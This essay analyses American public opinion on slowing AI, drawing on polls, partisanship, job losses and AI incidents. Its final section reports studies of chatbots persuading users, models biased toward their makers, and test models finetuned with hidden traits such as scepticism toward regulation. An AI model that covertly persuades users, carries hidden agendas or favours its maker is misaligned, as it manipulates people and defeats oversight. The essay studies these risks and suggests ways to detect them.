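The evidence on dependence so far concerns work. In a Rutgers survey, about three in ten employed Americans said their job requires AI, but no national survey seems to have counted the patients or pupils who depend on an agent. Fewer than one in ten adults in the Rutgers survey would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment, and about half (45% to 54%, depending on the decision) wanted no AI involved. A hospital that lost an agent making such decisions unsupervised could hardly claim that patients wanted it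 back. But few people would object to an agent that books appointments, so dependence on that kind of agent can grow without public argument.

Rutgers could already test whether dependence on AI at work changes opinion, because it asks workers whether their job requires AI and asks everyone about strict regulation. If workers who have to use AI were much less supportive of strict regulation than other workers, that would be an early warning that dependence could erode support. Another would be hospital associations or school boards testifying that an AI bill would interrupt their services.

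### An appeal from the company

A company could try to turn users against a slowdown before agents become indispensable. Polls on a pause don't mention what respondents would personally lose, but an advertisement could. It might say "Congress wants to switch off your assistant," which would be false of nearly every current proposal, though users would have to read the bill to find that out.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a proposal for third-party testing of AI systems. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised it. Having supported testing, the leading labs would currently find it awkward to tell customers that the tests will take away their chatbot. But outside testing would restrict a lab far less than a cap on training, so this praise is a poor guide to how the companies would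 respond to a cap.

Companies would also have to overcome distrust. In May CBS News (2026) asked Americans why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted to gain power and replace workers, and smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science or make tasks easier. A chief executive who appealed to users would face those suspicions, but a nurse or a hairdresser making the same appeal might not. Campaigns that show ordinary people using AI at work and barely mention the companies funding the campaign are therefore worth watching for.

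### Parties taking sides

Democrats and Republicans have swapped positions on AI in under two years. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told Rutgers they were confident AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%. Overall confidence stayed at 46%, so the swap does not show in the national figure. Growing chatbot use is an unlikely cause, because it would have had to push the two parties in opposite directions.

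A likelier cause is that people with no firm view on a technical subject adopt the view of politicians they trust. If opposing a slowdown became part of being a Republican, support would fall even among Republicans who had never used a chatbot. So far, Democrats and Republicans have differed more in their feelings about AI than on policy. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, while the gap on confidence was 12 points. CBS News found in mid-September that views of AI did not closely follow age or party. Trump's influence on the subject also has limits, since 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times.

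Most adults might still support a slowdown even after strong partisan sorting. Suppose three in ten adults are Republicans, and the share of Republicans who say AI is developing too fast drops to 30%, from the 54% that Labow reports. The national figure would fall by about seven points, from 64% to 57%.

The damage would be greater in Congress. A bill needs votes from both parties to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto one until January 2029. A slowdown that most Americans but few Republicans supported would probably fail. If the gap between the parties on strict regulation widened from five points towards the 12-point gap on confidence, that would suggest AI policy was becoming a party issue. But a Democratic president who championed AI might make Republicans more sceptical of it.

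### Job losses

In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He expects AI to destroy jobs, and he doubts that arguments about national productivity will console the people who lose them. Voters gave AI little weight in 2026, but job losses could plausibly make it matter more to them.

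Most Americans in the May poll expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, as they had for the past year, so current opinion already reflects that fear. Job losses would add support for a slowdown only if people saw them happen. If a million Americans lost their jobs to AI, they would make up about 0.4% of adults, too few to change a national poll on their own. The effect would have to spread through relatives, colleagues and the news, and it would depend on whether people blamed AI. An employer can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and voters may believe it.

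Job losses might not lead people to support a slowdown of frontier AI, however. Suppose an insurer replaces 40 claims handlers with agents that run on a model released last year. A pause on training would leave those agents running. Chatbot users are reassured that a pause would not take away existing products, but for the same reason it would not help people whom those products have replaced. They would have more reason to demand money or limits on how employers use AI. McGuire himself recommends income support, help with moving into new work and taxes on AI's gains, and he calls a "draconian pause" politically unsustainable.

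A pause should appeal more to people who still have a job and fear that the next model will take it. These may be the same people who rely on AI at work, which complicates the argument that dependence will erode support for a slowdown. If an office lays off three of its ten staff and gives the other seven an agent, the seven depend on the agent and also know that their colleagues lost their jobs to it. They might defend the agent, or they might want its successor to arrive later.

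Young adults use chatbots the most, so they will probably be the first to show which fear is stronger. In May they were somewhat less likely than older people to expect AI to reduce jobs, though most of them did expect it. By late September, the Los Angeles Times reports, people under 30 were more concerned about the pace of AI than people over 60. Union campaigns will also be evidence. If unions campaign for rules on layoffs and say nothing about new models, job losses will have strengthened a movement other than the one for a slowdown.

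### Serious incidents

An AI accident could raise support for a slowdown quickly, because it would give people a reason to fear the next model. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the most serious incident so far. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%.

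A pollster has to ask the same question before and after such news to find out whether it changed opinion. Only one published comparison comes close to this. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports that 36% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos in August that AI was having a negative impact on society, and 39% said so in a four-day poll that ended on 20 September. The other pairs of polls that seem to show a trend used different questions.

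| Earlier poll | Later poll | Apparent change | Same question? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters/Ipsos, August: AI has a negative impact, 36% | Reuters/Ipsos, September: 39% | Up 3 points | Yes |
| Pew, February: AI is advancing too quickly, 63% | AP-NORC, September: AI is developing too fast, 64% | Up 1 point | No |
| Economist/YouGov, May: AI is moving too fast, 71% | AP-NORC, September: AI is developing too fast, 64% | Down 7 points | No |
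| Ipsos, March: agree that AI development needs to slow, 66% | Reuters/Ipsos, September: slowing AI development would be a good thing, 55% | Down 11 points | No |

The difference between the last two rows is more likely due to the polls' wording, as with the polls of spring 2023, than to Americans becoming less worried about AI during its most alarming summer. Only 13% of September's Reuters/Ipsos respondents thought that slowing AI development would be a bad thing.

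The three-point rise in the first row could be chance. If the August sample was about as large as September's 1,277, random variation could produce a change of nearly four points. The August poll was also taken after the break-in, so comparing the two months can't show the break-in's effect. The 39% was the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March, which suggests that opinion is worse than it was before the break-in, but many other events in those months could have caused the change.

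The public's reaction therefore looks modest at most, and ignorance doesn't explain it, because 69% of respondents said they had been following the AI companies' calls for a slowdown. Perhaps the break-in seemed remote because most people have never used Hugging Face and nobody they knew was hurt. But only half of the respondents called AI's impact positive or negative, so an incident that affected ordinary people could sway many who are undecided.

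The companies reacted more strongly. Fortune reports widespread alarm inside and outside the labs after the break-in, and people from several labs asked for government help that month. Experts told the magazine that no company could credibly slow down alone, because it could lose ground to less cautious rivals. So an incident can make a slowdown more likely without changing the polls much.

The type of AI failure would also affect which rules people demanded. If agents with access to people's bank accounts began emptying them, the users most dependent on agents would be the victims. They might want the product taken off the market, which most slowdown proposals don't include. McGuire warns that the longer lawmakers wait, the more likely they are to write hasty rules after a crisis, and that such rules could damage the industry and fail to protect people. Users who lost a working assistant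 to such a law would have better grounds for complaint than they have now.

Polls taken a few months after the next serious AI incident will matter more than those taken in the first week, because a lasting rise in support for a slowdown would give legislators time to act.

### What chatbots tell their users about AI policy

Chatbots could also influence the debate directly, because people can ask them whether AI should slow down. Few other industries sell a product that can argue about the laws that would restrict it. Research has shown that chatbots can persuade people, but this doesn't show that they are turning users against a slowdown.

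The strongest evidence that chatbots can persuade people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy position, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that chatted about something non-political. Elite debaters, who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes, moved it by about eight. Of the people who had opposed the position they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

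The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they could supply, about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted them to messages of human length at human speed, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants were also paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes on one subject, and few people have conversations like that about AI policy. Labow reports that 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot in the midterms. If all of them had one conversation with a chatbot that argued against a slowdown as effectively as the AI systems in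 the experiments, national support would be about 2.7 points lower at first and 0.4 points lower after some months. This treats points on the agreement scale as percentage points of support. Repeated conversations might sustain or add to the effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future research.

These figures also depend on chatbots arguing against a slowdown, and there is little sign that they do. The AI vendor Opper asked six models whether governments should leave AI unregulated. Five answered in favor of keeping oversight, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast did not. The test was informal, and different wording could change the answers.

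In a larger study, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Their median answer was 10%, twice the median of 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, though a minority of very worried researchers raised the human average to 16%. In 88% of their answers, the models gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, including published surveys of experts. If users take such answers seriously, chatbots may currently be increasing support for a slowdown.

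Other tests found biases that could work in the industry's favour. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI described their own maker's controversies more favourably than other companies'. The effect ranged from 0.04 for OpenAI to 0.15 for xAI, on a scale where 1 would mean complete bias towards the maker. The paper found no such bias in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. When asked whether an accusation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested OpenAI's data was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more, DeepSeek's own model answered that the accusation alone was not.

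Loyalty to a company doesn't necessarily mean opposing a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive has called for a slower race, so a model that favoured Anthropic might also favour slowing down. The newest models from all four companies were the least biased. The companies may have made them less biased, or newer models may be better at recognising a test.

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models often ranked AI first when they recommended investments, subjects to study or careers. The models' salary estimates also rose by about 10% when the researchers changed only a job's title to an AI-related one. These findings don't concern regulation, but a student who follows such advice into an AI career gains a personal stake in the industry's growth.

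A company could also deliberately train a model to oppose regulation. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes test models with hidden traits, including scepticism towards AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific legislation. There is no published evidence that a commercial chatbot has such a trait. According to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), OpenAI instructs its models not to have a political agenda and Anthropic publishes a score for even-handedness, but xAI has stated a political aim. When Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, only the answers from xAI's Grok had shifted noticeably with politics in Washington. Newer chatbots on conservative social media sites are more openly partisan. If people start choosing chatbots that match their party, the chatbots could deepen the division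 between the parties over AI.

Simple warnings give users some protection against AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to an AI that was instructed to change their political views. A short warning that AI can be made to persuade, and may present information selectively, cut the change in opinion by about half. The result has not yet been peer reviewed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 British adults, found that telling people they were talking to an AI made little difference, but telling them it intended to persuade them reduced its influence. New York's reminders and the EU's chatbot rule, which took effect in August 2026, tell users only that they are talking to a machine, so they would do little to stop a chatbot from arguing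 for its maker's interests.

The clearest evidence of such steering would be a change in what one company's models say about slowing AI soon after a bill threatened that company, while its rivals' models kept giving the same answers. To detect it, researchers would have to ask all the models the same questions before and after the bill appeared. Nobody seems to be doing this regularly.
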